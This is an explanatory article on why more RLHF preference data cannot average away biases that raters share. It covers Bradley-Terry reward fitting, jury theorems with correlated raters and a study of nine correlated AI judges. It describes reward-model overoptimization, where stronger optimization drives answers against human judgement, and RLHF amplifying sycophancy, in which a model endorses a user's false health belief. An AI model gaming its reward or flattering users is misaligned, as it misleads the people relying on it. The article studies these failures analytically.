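# Why more preference data cannot average away biases that raters share

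## How rater choices become a reward, and why bias differs from noise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good. For example, no formula measures whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, but people can usually pick the better of two letters, even if they could not write a good one themselves. RLHF uses many of these choices to score answers, and trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

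The reward reflects whatever preferences the raters share. If most of them prefer longer answers, their choices reflect that preference as well as their judgement of quality. Collecting more choices, the usual remedy for unreliable data, reduces the error from careless or erratic raters but doesn't remove a shared bias, because a larger sample only measures that bias more precisely.

### From comparisons to a score

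The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

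*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The first step used roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers. The reward model used 33,000 prompts. For each prompt they were shown, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The last step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors.

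In a comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. This provides very little information. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training. A win also doesn't mean that the answer was good, since it may only be less wrong than the other.

The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the raters' choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

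$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r is an answer's score, and the function σ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The gap equals the log-odds that a rater prefers A. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

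Fitting the scores means minimising a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. It is small when the model scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when the model scored it well below.

Suppose 100 raters see the same two answers and 70 pick A. If the reward model scores the answers equally, the average loss is 0.693. If it scores A higher by 2, the loss rises to 0.727, because the model then predicts 88 votes for A and the loss heavily penalizes that prediction for the 30 raters who chose B. The loss is lowest, at 0.611, when A leads by 0.85, where the predicted share matches the actual 70%. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the general rule: training adjusts the reward model's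 win probabilities until they align with the human win rates in the data, which are the loss's only standard for which answer is better.

### From a score to behaviour

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. A developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a stable alternative to reinforcement learning. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

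Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes an answer, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this can carry it into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

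The fraction compares the probability of answer y to prompt x under the new model with its probability under the starting one. The average of its logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The larger the optimization strength β, the less training penalizes departures from the starting model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), as many other papers do, instead uses β for the weight of the penalty, so a larger value there keeps the new model closer to the starting one. The penalty in that paper is meant to discourage the model from collapsing into one type of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted.

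*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) traces how a bias carries through this training by using the ideal result for a fixed reward model. That result multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), then rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose the starting model produces the two answers above, with their gap of 0.85, equally often. Counting only those two, the trained model produces A 70% of the time at β = 1, the same rate at which raters chose it. At β = 5, training amplifies that preference, and the model produces A 98.6% of the time.

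In the summarization project, light optimization produced summaries that raters liked better, but under heavier optimization their actual preferences diverged from the predicted ones, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares the two methods by how far each moves the model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning has to move the model further than best-of-N does, both to improve answers and to make them worse. But the relation between the reward model's score and the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the truth in such experiments, looks similar for both methods. So a fault in the reward is likely to matter whichever method a developer picks.

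### A scale that scatters and a scale that reads heavy

Some of these faults come from errors in the raters' choices, where the kind of error matters more than the amount. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses a bathroom scale to explain the difference between bias and noise, as NBC New York recounts. The scale is biased if it overstates a person's weight by the same amount every day, and noisy if it reads high on Monday and low on Tuesday.

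Suppose the person weighs 70 kilos and the noisy scale typically misses by 2 kilos, in either direction. The average of four readings typically misses by 1 kilo, of a hundred by 0.2, and of ten thousand by 0.02. The typical error is divided by the square root of the number of readings, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. This cancelling is almost part of the definition of random error. The JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and notes that its expected value is generally assumed to be zero.

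Now let the scale scatter as before and also read 2 kilos heavy. The expected squared error of the average of n readings is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{scatter}^2}{n} = 4 + \frac{4}{n}$$

which is 8 for a single reading and 4.04 for a hundred. It never falls below 4. What does change is the owner's confidence. After four readings the average is about 72, give or take 2, and the true weight is still in play. After a hundred it is 72, give or take 0.4, and the owner will rule out the right answer.

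Preference labels behave in much the same way, except that random errors don't fully average out. Suppose raters would choose the better answer 90% of the time but click at random on a fifth of the comparisons. The recorded share drops to 82%, so the fitted reward gap is too small, however many labels there are. The better answer still scores higher, and more labels make that ranking clearer. But a shared bias can make the worse answer score higher, and more labels then make the wrong ranking look more certain.

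Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that prolonged stress shifts what raters prefer, though they offer this as a hypothesis and give no measurements of the size of the shift. In their example, a fifth of all labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. A 50–50 split would become 53–47, and the fitted reward gap would move from zero to about 0.12. If the effects of strain were independent between raters and centred on zero, they would average out. But as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a persistent push in one direction remains even when every rater works independently. Correlated errors also reduce how much each extra label adds, but the bias does not depend on them.

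Calling a tendency in raters' choices a bias requires a standard outside those choices. The summarization researchers used their own judgement of what made a good summary. In an earlier project, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that its researchers thought were fairly poor, and the labels alone would not have shown the problem. The later team therefore trained its labellers closely and monitored them, and the labellers came to agree with the researchers on 77% of a set of test comparisons.

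### What "more data" can mean

Advice to collect more preference data is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters here.

Collecting more preference data can mean asking several people about the same pair of answers, which is the closest match to repeating a measurement. It gives a more exact estimate of how the raters split on that pair, including any bias they share. In InstructGPT, only one contractor labeled most comparisons because of cost, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Extra labels would have helped reduce the effect of slips and show where the contractors really disagreed.

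More often, collecting more preference data means adding new comparisons, with new prompts and new answers. A reward model pools what it learns across similar pairs, so the noise still averages out even if each pair has one label. New comparisons can also separate the effects of two qualities that occur together, which repeated labels on the same pairs cannot. If nearly every long answer in a small dataset is also the more accurate one, the reward model cannot distinguish a preference for length from a preference for accuracy. A wider set that includes long wrong answers and short right ones can separate the two, provided that raters choose the right ones.

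Measured gains from more comparisons therefore need careful interpretation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1%. Accuracy meant predicting labellers' choices on held-out pairs, so a reward model that learned a bias the labellers shared would score better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replaces human labels with labels from a large gold reward model, which it also treats as the truth. It fits a law that relates performance to the amount of preference data and to how far training moves the model, with an R² of 97% to 99% in its experiments. This is a sensible design for studying noise and limited data, but it leaves out the case in which the labellers as a group are wrong.

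Finally, more data can mean more kinds of rater. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, treats each annotator as a draw from a population, with their own unobserved reward function. Recruiting from a different population changes the average that the reward model estimates, which repeated labels or new comparisons from the same workforce cannot do. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A broader pool would weaken a taste peculiar to them, but not one that nearly everybody shares.

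### Who does the rating

AI companies now hire professional workers through specialist vendors to produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Ordinary users also contribute when they pick the better of two chatbot answers or click a thumb up or down. Depending on the product, a company may train on those clicks or only use them to compare models.

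The remaining judges are language models. A developer gives one the prompt, the two answers and written instructions, and uses its verdict in place of a person's. One widely used set of instructions includes a warning not to be swayed by the length or order of the answers, which suggests its designers were worried about those biases. AI verdicts are cheap, and many teams without the budget for human data rely on them. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind the leading models. Ten thousand verdicts from one AI judge all share that judge's biases, so collecting more of them does not average those biases away.

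Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to real preference data. One view is that the labels are biased, because raters reward features that do not make an answer better and the reward model learns to do the same. Another is that the bias comes from the learner. Wang and colleagues, who trained on 15 million pairs drawn from forum votes, suggest that some well-known weaknesses of reward models may come from too little training data, in which case collecting more is the right response. Part of the apparent bias may also not be an error, since people may really want fuller or friendlier answers, and the reward should then reflect that. Those who find a bias in the labels can either change who rates, or how, so that the bias never enters the data, or keep the same raters, estimate the bias and remove it from the reward.

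## What happens to majority voting when raters err together

A simple way to try to get a more reliable label is to ask several raters about the same pair of answers and take the majority's choice. The mathematical case for this goes back to the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a large enough jury deciding by majority is nearly certain to reach the right verdict if jurors are usually right and err independently. Raters of AI answers may meet neither condition.

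### Condorcet's theorem

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann set out the simplest version of the jury theorem. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. Every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing correctly. The voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

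The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. If p is 0.75, the share of correct votes averages 75% in a group of any size, but it typically differs from that average by 13 percentage points among 11 voters and by 4 among 101. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below 50%, which is 25 points below the average. That is about two typical deviations for 11 voters and nearly six for 101. So the majority is right 96.6% of the time with 11 voters and practically always with 101.

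Adding two voters to a group changes the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. The change can correct a wrong verdict or spoil a right one, and the ratio of corrected to spoiled verdicts is p to 1 − p, where p is each voter's chance of being right. At p = 0.75, the ratio is three to one, so every enlargement helps.

The same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate when their members are usually wrong. If each rater is right with probability p = 0.4, adding two raters makes three correct verdicts wrong for every two wrong verdicts it corrects, and a majority vote among 101 raters is right only 2% of the time.

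### When most raters are wrong on some comparisons

A rater's probability p of picking the better answer varies from one comparison to another. Raters may judge most comparisons well but still prefer a worse answer when it is longer. Suppose that on 70% of comparisons each rater picks the better answer with probability 0.75. On the other 30% the worse answer is longer, and each rater picks the better answer with probability 0.4. The raters never confer, so their votes on any one comparison are independent.

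A single rater is right 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 64.5% of the time. Majorities do as follows:

| Raters | Right on the ordinary 70% | Right on the 30% with a longer, worse answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 35.2% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 31.7% | 72.3% |
| 11 | 96.6% | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| 15 | 98.3% | 21.3% | 75.2% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 70.6% |
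| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises as raters are added, peaks at 15 raters and then falls towards 70%. Each increase makes the majority vote more accurate on the ordinary comparisons and less accurate on the others. Going from 11 raters to 13 raises overall accuracy by 0.7 points through the ordinary comparisons and lowers it by 0.5 through the others. Going from 15 to 17 adds only about 0.3 points through the ordinary comparisons, where there is little room left for improvement, and still takes away 0.4 through the others.

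Applying Condorcet's theorem to an average rater accuracy of 64.5% would predict that a majority vote is right 84% of the time with 11 raters and more than 99% of the time with 101. But an average above one half is not enough to ensure these gains. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often most raters are wrong on the same comparison, which the average does not show.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the underlying problem as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, competence and independence. Each looks reasonable on its own, but no single way of viewing the votes satisfies both. Over the whole set of comparisons, these raters are competent, but their votes are not independent. If one rater errs, the comparison is more likely to contain a long, bad answer, so the other raters are more likely to have erred too. On any single comparison, the votes are independent, but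 the raters may not be competent.

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) replaces the competence assumption with a weaker one, called a tendency to competence. Voters may be worse than chance on some questions, but questions on which they are better than chance by any given amount must be at least as common as questions on which they are worse by the same amount. Under this condition, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, though their accuracy no longer approaches 100%.

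The raters in the table do not meet even this weaker condition, because their competence is 0.4 on 30% of comparisons and never 0.6. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.75 on the ordinary comparisons, the condition would hold. Accuracy would be lower at every panel size, but it would climb steadily from 54% towards 70%. So whether a bigger panel of real raters helps or hurts depends on how their competence varies across comparisons, which nobody can determine from the votes alone.

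Raters who are right more often than not can't correct a shared bias by reversing all their judgments. Dietrich and Spiekermann report the argument that people can't stay systematically wrong for long, because a voter who discovers that their judgments are worse than chance can reverse them. This argument has some force for voters who are wrong across the board, but a rater who is right 64.5% of the time would do worse by reversing everything. That rater would have to reverse only the judgments that length had distorted, which requires a gold label, or at least good reason to suspect length in particular.

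### When the evidence itself misleads

Raters can also be wrong together without misjudging the evidence. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2002), an early version of an article published in 2004, Dietrich and List describe a case in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. No juror can think of how the hair got there unless the person was there too. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they would all see the same misleading evidence.

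In Condorcet's model each juror receives a separate signal about the truth, while in Dietrich and List's model all jurors vote on a single body of evidence that the truth produces. They may read it differently, and some may miss parts of it, but the truth affects their votes only through the evidence. The model includes an ideal observer, who doesn't know the truth but gives the best possible reading of the evidence. Each juror matches that reading with a probability above one half, and the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence.

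The proof applies Condorcet's argument to the ideal reading of the evidence instead of the truth. For any given body of evidence, jurors are independent and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading, so the probability that the majority matches it approaches 1 as the jury grows. In the limit, the majority is correct whenever the ideal reading is correct. Averaged over all possible bodies of evidence, the probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence doesn't mislead.

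Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it as the ideal observer would 80% of the time. One juror is then right in 74% of cases, 72% from reading good evidence correctly and 2% from misreading misleading evidence. A majority of 11 jurors is right in 89%. Adding more jurors can't raise accuracy above 90%, and neither can making them better at reading the evidence.

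Rating fits this model closely, since everyone who labels a comparison sees the same prompt and the same two answers. If one answer cites a plausible court ruling that doesn't exist, a hundred careful readers may all prefer it. A rater who looks up the ruling adds outside evidence, which is the exception Dietrich and List allow. Condorcet's conclusion would hold again if each juror could contribute an independent item of evidence and the supply of such items were unlimited.

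Raters who prefer a worse answer because it is longer, by contrast, misread sound evidence, since an ideal reader of the two answers would see that the longer one is worse. Dietrich and List's competence assumption rules out this kind of misreading. Better or better-trained raters could fix it, but only more evidence can help when an invented ruling looks real.

### The effective number of votes

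In these examples, the raters' errors cluster on the same items. Survey statisticians use a standard measure, the effective number of votes, to express how much information is lost when errors cluster.

Score a correct vote as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Let each vote have variance v, and let every pair of votes have correlation ρ, so that each pair has covariance ρv. The share of correct votes is the sum of n votes divided by n. Its variance contains n terms for the votes themselves and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

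$$\text{Var(share)} = \frac{nv + n(n-1)\rho v}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The share among m independent votes would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A group of n raters is worth n independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and one if they are perfectly correlated. For any correlation ρ in between, the number approaches 1/ρ as n grows. If ρ is 0.1, ten raters are worth 5.3 independent votes, a hundred are worth 9.2, and a million are worth slightly less than ten.

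The formula also applies to the raters in the table. Two raters' votes on a randomly chosen comparison are correlated because both depend on which kind of comparison it is. The kind of comparison contributes a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.4)² = 0.0257, and a single vote has a total variance of 0.645 × 0.355 = 0.229. The correlation ρ is the ratio of the two, 0.11. Eleven raters are therefore equivalent to 5.2 independent votes and 101 raters to 8.3, and adding more raters cannot raise this number above 8.9.

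As the panel grows from 11 to 101 raters, the effective number of votes rises by more than half, but the accuracy of the majority falls from 75.0% to 70.6%. Both can happen because the effective number measures only precision. The larger panel estimates more precisely what raters in general prefer on each comparison, and on 30% of comparisons they prefer the worse answer.

Raters' votes can also be correlated when the raters share no bias. Suppose 11 raters all copy one colleague, who is right 75% of the time on every kind of comparison. Their votes are perfectly correlated, so the effective number of independent votes is 1 and the majority is also right 75% of the time. The money spent on the other ten votes is wasted. But a second panel that copied someone else would make its mistakes on other comparisons and add a second independent vote.

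Suppose 11 independent raters see only comparisons in which the worse answer is longer. Their votes on any one comparison are uncorrelated, so they count as a full 11 votes, but the majority is right only 24.7% of the time. A new panel from the same population would most likely make the same mistake.

Correlation between raters' errors keeps the scatter from averaging out, because the variance can't fall below ρv however many raters vote on an item, but it doesn't change the bias. Adding new comparisons can cancel the copiers' mistakes, which have no consistent direction from one comparison to the next, but not a shared preference for longer responses. A reward model fitted to the votes will learn that preference.

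### How much correlation the theorem tolerates

Adding voters can still help when their votes are correlated. The political scientist Krishna Ladha examined how much correlation the Condorcet jury theorem can tolerate in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, which circulated in 1991 and appeared in a journal in 1992. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) summarizes his finding that a group's majority vote still becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, as long as the average covariance between voters is small enough.

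The variance above gives a rough limit on how often the majority errs. The majority is wrong when the share of correct votes falls from its average, p, to below one half. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, the probability of this is at most the variance of the share divided by (p − ½)². For a very large group with p = 0.75, this limit is 3% if ρ = 0.01 and 30% if ρ = 0.1. The limit approaches zero only if the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but a majority can approach certainty even when the correlation doesn't shrink. For example, voters who are right 90% of the time on some questions and 60% on others have correlated votes, yet the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right on both kinds of question, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question.

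The average correlation does shrink in some realistic settings. Pivato proves a more general version of Ladha's result and shows that it covers voters who influence one another through a social network, if the network isn't too densely connected, and deliberation in which nobody is too influential. If each rater swaps opinions with ten colleagues, each is linked to a tenth of the others in a workforce of 101 but only a thousandth in a workforce of 10,001, so the average correlation between pairs falls as the workforce grows.

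But a taste that nearly every rater has links every pair of raters, even those who have never met, so hiring more people with the same taste doesn't lower the average correlation. If the taste is also strong enough to make most raters judge some comparisons wrongly, the majority's accuracy can't approach 100%. This is why the raters in the table end up at 70% accuracy, although their correlation is only 0.11. Some forms of contagion also limit the accuracy of large groups. Pivato describes later work by Ladha and by Sven Berg on an urn model in which opinions spread from voter to voter, and the group's accuracy levelled off below 100% but stayed higher than an individual's.

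Those results are about very large groups, and most preference data has only a few votes per item. For small juries Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, give a formula in which all jurors are equally competent and every pair has the same correlation c. For three jurors it simplifies, and the gain over a single juror is

$$p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3c)$$

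Three jurors are therefore more accurate than one only if c is below one third, however competent they are. Enlarging the jury can also lower its accuracy. With p = 0.75 and c = 0.25, three jurors are right 77.3% of the time and five are right 76.5%. The formula includes only correlations between pairs, ignoring any further dependence among three or more jurors. It also allows only weak correlation in large juries, so it suits small groups better.

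Majority voting is more accurate when raters' errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent, as Kaniovski (2008) proves for juries of equally competent members. Suppose three raters are each wrong on a quarter of comparisons, but never on the same ones. At least two of them are right every time, so the majority never errs. Their correlation is −1/3, and the formula for the effective number gives nine votes. A small panel of people who make different mistakes can therefore be worth more than its size. Large panels can't have much negative correlation, because n raters can't all disagree with one another, and the average correlation can't fall below −1/(n − 1).

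### Nine AI judges

AI judges are a good way to test how shared errors affect majority voting, because a researcher can ask every judge the same thousand questions and see which ones each gets wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) did this with nine language models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Developers often hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes, so that a panel's votes are nearly independent.

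The main test used three language datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Each item had been labelled by a hundred people, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. Another test used RewardBench, which is closer to what raters do because the judges choose the better of two AI answers. Each pair has a fixed right answer.

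Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated between each pair of judges and put the average correlation into the formula for the effective number of votes. To predict how a panel with independent errors would do, Kohli simulated votes from each judge's pattern of errors, with separate patterns for easy, medium and hard items. Kohli classed items as harder when human annotators had disagreed about them more.

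| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel majority | Independent prediction | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

Nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. The panel's accuracy fell short of the accuracy predicted for independent judges by 8 to 22 points on the three language datasets and by 7 points on RewardBench. The best single judge beat the panel on every dataset except MNLI, where the panel's lead of 0.2 points is within the noise. On MNLI, the first five judges were already worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and with a correlation of 0.39, no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

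The judges tended to err on the same items. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

Using judges from different companies helped very little. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated on MNLI than judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it, to 1.94.

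Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. Using the correct answers to give more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's classic method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without any correct answers. It closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI, the best stable result, but did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI. Weights chosen to offset the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

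Weighting works when some judges are right where others are wrong, because it can give more influence to those who are right. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, no weighting could have produced the right answer, since no judge had given it. Dawid and Skene's method infers reliability largely from agreement, so judges who share a mistake can look reliable because of it. Picking the best single judge would have worked better on three of the four datasets, but identifying that judge requires correct answers.

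Some of the judges' "errors" are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where human annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had sided with the panel. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure of the four datasets. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may share more or fewer of their mistakes.

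Kohli also estimates that human annotators are about twice as independent, with ten of them worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison needs some caution because Kohli had only the pooled labels for each item and simulated the human panels by drawing from them at random, which leaves out any tendency of particular people to err together. Kohli also treated the majority choice of the same annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

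## Why a reward model trained on biased choices converges on the bias

If raters' choices depend partly on response length, a reward model's scores can predict those choices accurately only if they depend on length too. More comparisons make the predictions more accurate, so they bring the scores closer to values that include the bias.

### Quality and bias in a single score

Suppose that a rater's log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B have two parts:

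$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(a_A - a_B)$$

Here q is an answer's quality by the standard in use, a measures a spurious attribute such as length, and b is how strongly a rater prefers that attribute. If b is zero, only quality affects the rater's choice. If b is positive for most raters, they share a bias.

The Bradley-Terry model sets the same log-odds equal to the difference between two rewards, so the best-fitting reward is

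$$r = q + b\,a + c$$

where c is a constant that cancels in every comparison. The reward contains quality and bias added together, and nothing in the loss separates them.

Suppose a prompt has a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The correct answer leads by 0.5 in quality, so unbiased raters would choose it 62.2% of the time. But these raters like length, which adds 0.8 in the wrong answer's favor. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer are then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so they choose it only 42.6% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the correct answer 0.3 below the wrong one.

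Training would move the model away from the true quality gap even if it started there. Given these choices, the true gap of +0.5 has an average loss of 0.761, which is higher than the 0.693 from scoring both answers equally. The biased gap of −0.3 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.682.

The same bias leaves the ranking intact when the correct answer is longer. The log-odds are then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and 78.6% of raters choose correctly, more than if they had no bias. A bias toward length reverses the ranking only when a worse answer's extra length outweighs its lower quality.

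This can happen even if only some raters share the bias. If half of them ignore length and the extra length is worth 1.6 to the other half, 43.6% choose the correct answer and the learned gap is −0.26. Opposite biases mostly cancel. If the extra length is worth +0.8 to half the raters and −0.8 to the rest, 60.6% choose correctly and the learned gap is +0.43, close to the true gap of 0.5.

One derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), starts from biased raters. Each rater has a biased view of both answers' value and always picks the one that looks better. The choices look random only because raters differ. If their biases are independent draws from Gumbel distributions (bell-like curves with a longer right tail) with the same spread, the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model. If nearly all raters favour long answers,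 the draws for those answers centre on a higher value. The model still fits the choices perfectly, but its scores include the shift, so a good fit is not evidence that raters are unbiased.

### Why the choices can't separate the two parts

A win rate of 42.6% for the short answer has at least two explanations. Raters may be overrating length by 0.8, or they may be unbiased and the long answer may be better by 0.3. Both explanations predict the same choices, however many are collected. More generally, subtracting any amount from b and adding the corresponding amount of length to q leaves every predicted win rate unchanged.

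A developer can measure how much raters reward length, but can't tell from their choices alone how much of that reward is deserved. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that if a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The developer could include length as a feature and estimate its weight accurately, provided that the data contain long and short answers of similar quality in other respects. But longer answers often contain more useful information, so some of that weight may be deserved. Working out how much requires a gold label or an assumption.

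In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the outcomes. In one version, the user misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate, for example by counting half of all failures as successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then looks like one that succeeds 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option does succeed 70% of the time would behave the same way. An observer who sees only the two users' choices can do no better than guess which one is biased, however long they watch.

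This model describes learning from outcomes rather than rating pairs of answers, and the proof covers only a fixed bias. It remains an open question whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, where users discount evidence against what they already believe. But Biechy and colleagues show that an observer could detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user abandons that option. This test provides a different kind of evidence, which more observation of the same choices would not supply.

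### More labels around the wrong value

More labels do make the estimate of the reward gap more precise. If n raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them chooses the correct one, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With p = 0.426 and 100 labels, the standard error is 0.20. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table shows the typical interval around the learned gap of −0.3.

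| Labels | 95% interval | Includes the true quality gap, +0.5? | Includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.19 to +0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | −0.70 to +0.10 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | −0.43 to −0.17 | No | No |
| 10,000 | −0.34 to −0.26 | No | No |

With 20 labels, the interval around the estimated gap between the two answers includes both the true gap and zero, so either answer could be better. By 100 labels, it excludes the true gap but still includes zero. At about 175 labels, it typically excludes zero too, and from then on the data appear to show that the wrong answer is better. Collecting 10,000 labels instead of 100 makes the interval ten times narrower but doesn't move its centre.

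A small sample can produce the right ranking by luck. The correct answer gets a majority of 100 labels about 5% of the time, but a majority of 1,000 labels only about one time in a million.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, covers proofs that the fitted scores converge on the true ones and that their errors approach a normal distribution, which justifies intervals like these. But the "true" scores in such proofs are the ones that generate the choices, so for these raters they include the preference for length.

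Choosing comparisons more cleverly would not help either. The statistical review describes methods that select the comparisons expected to be most informative, where the answers' features differ greatly and the raters' choice is uncertain. These methods reach a given precision with fewer labels, but the estimate still converges on q + ba. Other methods assign each annotator a reliability that multiplies the reward gap in the predicted log-odds, but no positive multiplier can change the sign of −0.3. A highly reliable rater in this sense follows the group's score closely, including the part that comes from length.

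### What optimization does with the gap

The learned gap matters because the language model trains on it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the consequences for one spurious attribute, agreement with the user. They first derive how a given reward affects behaviour, then trace the reward back to the raters' choices.

In one of their example prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. Let A equal 1 for an answer that endorses this false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. A language model's sycophancy is the average of A over its answers to such prompts.

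Recall that ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results. If Z is the average multiplier, the new average of A is the starting model's average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of A leaves a covariance:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\text{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

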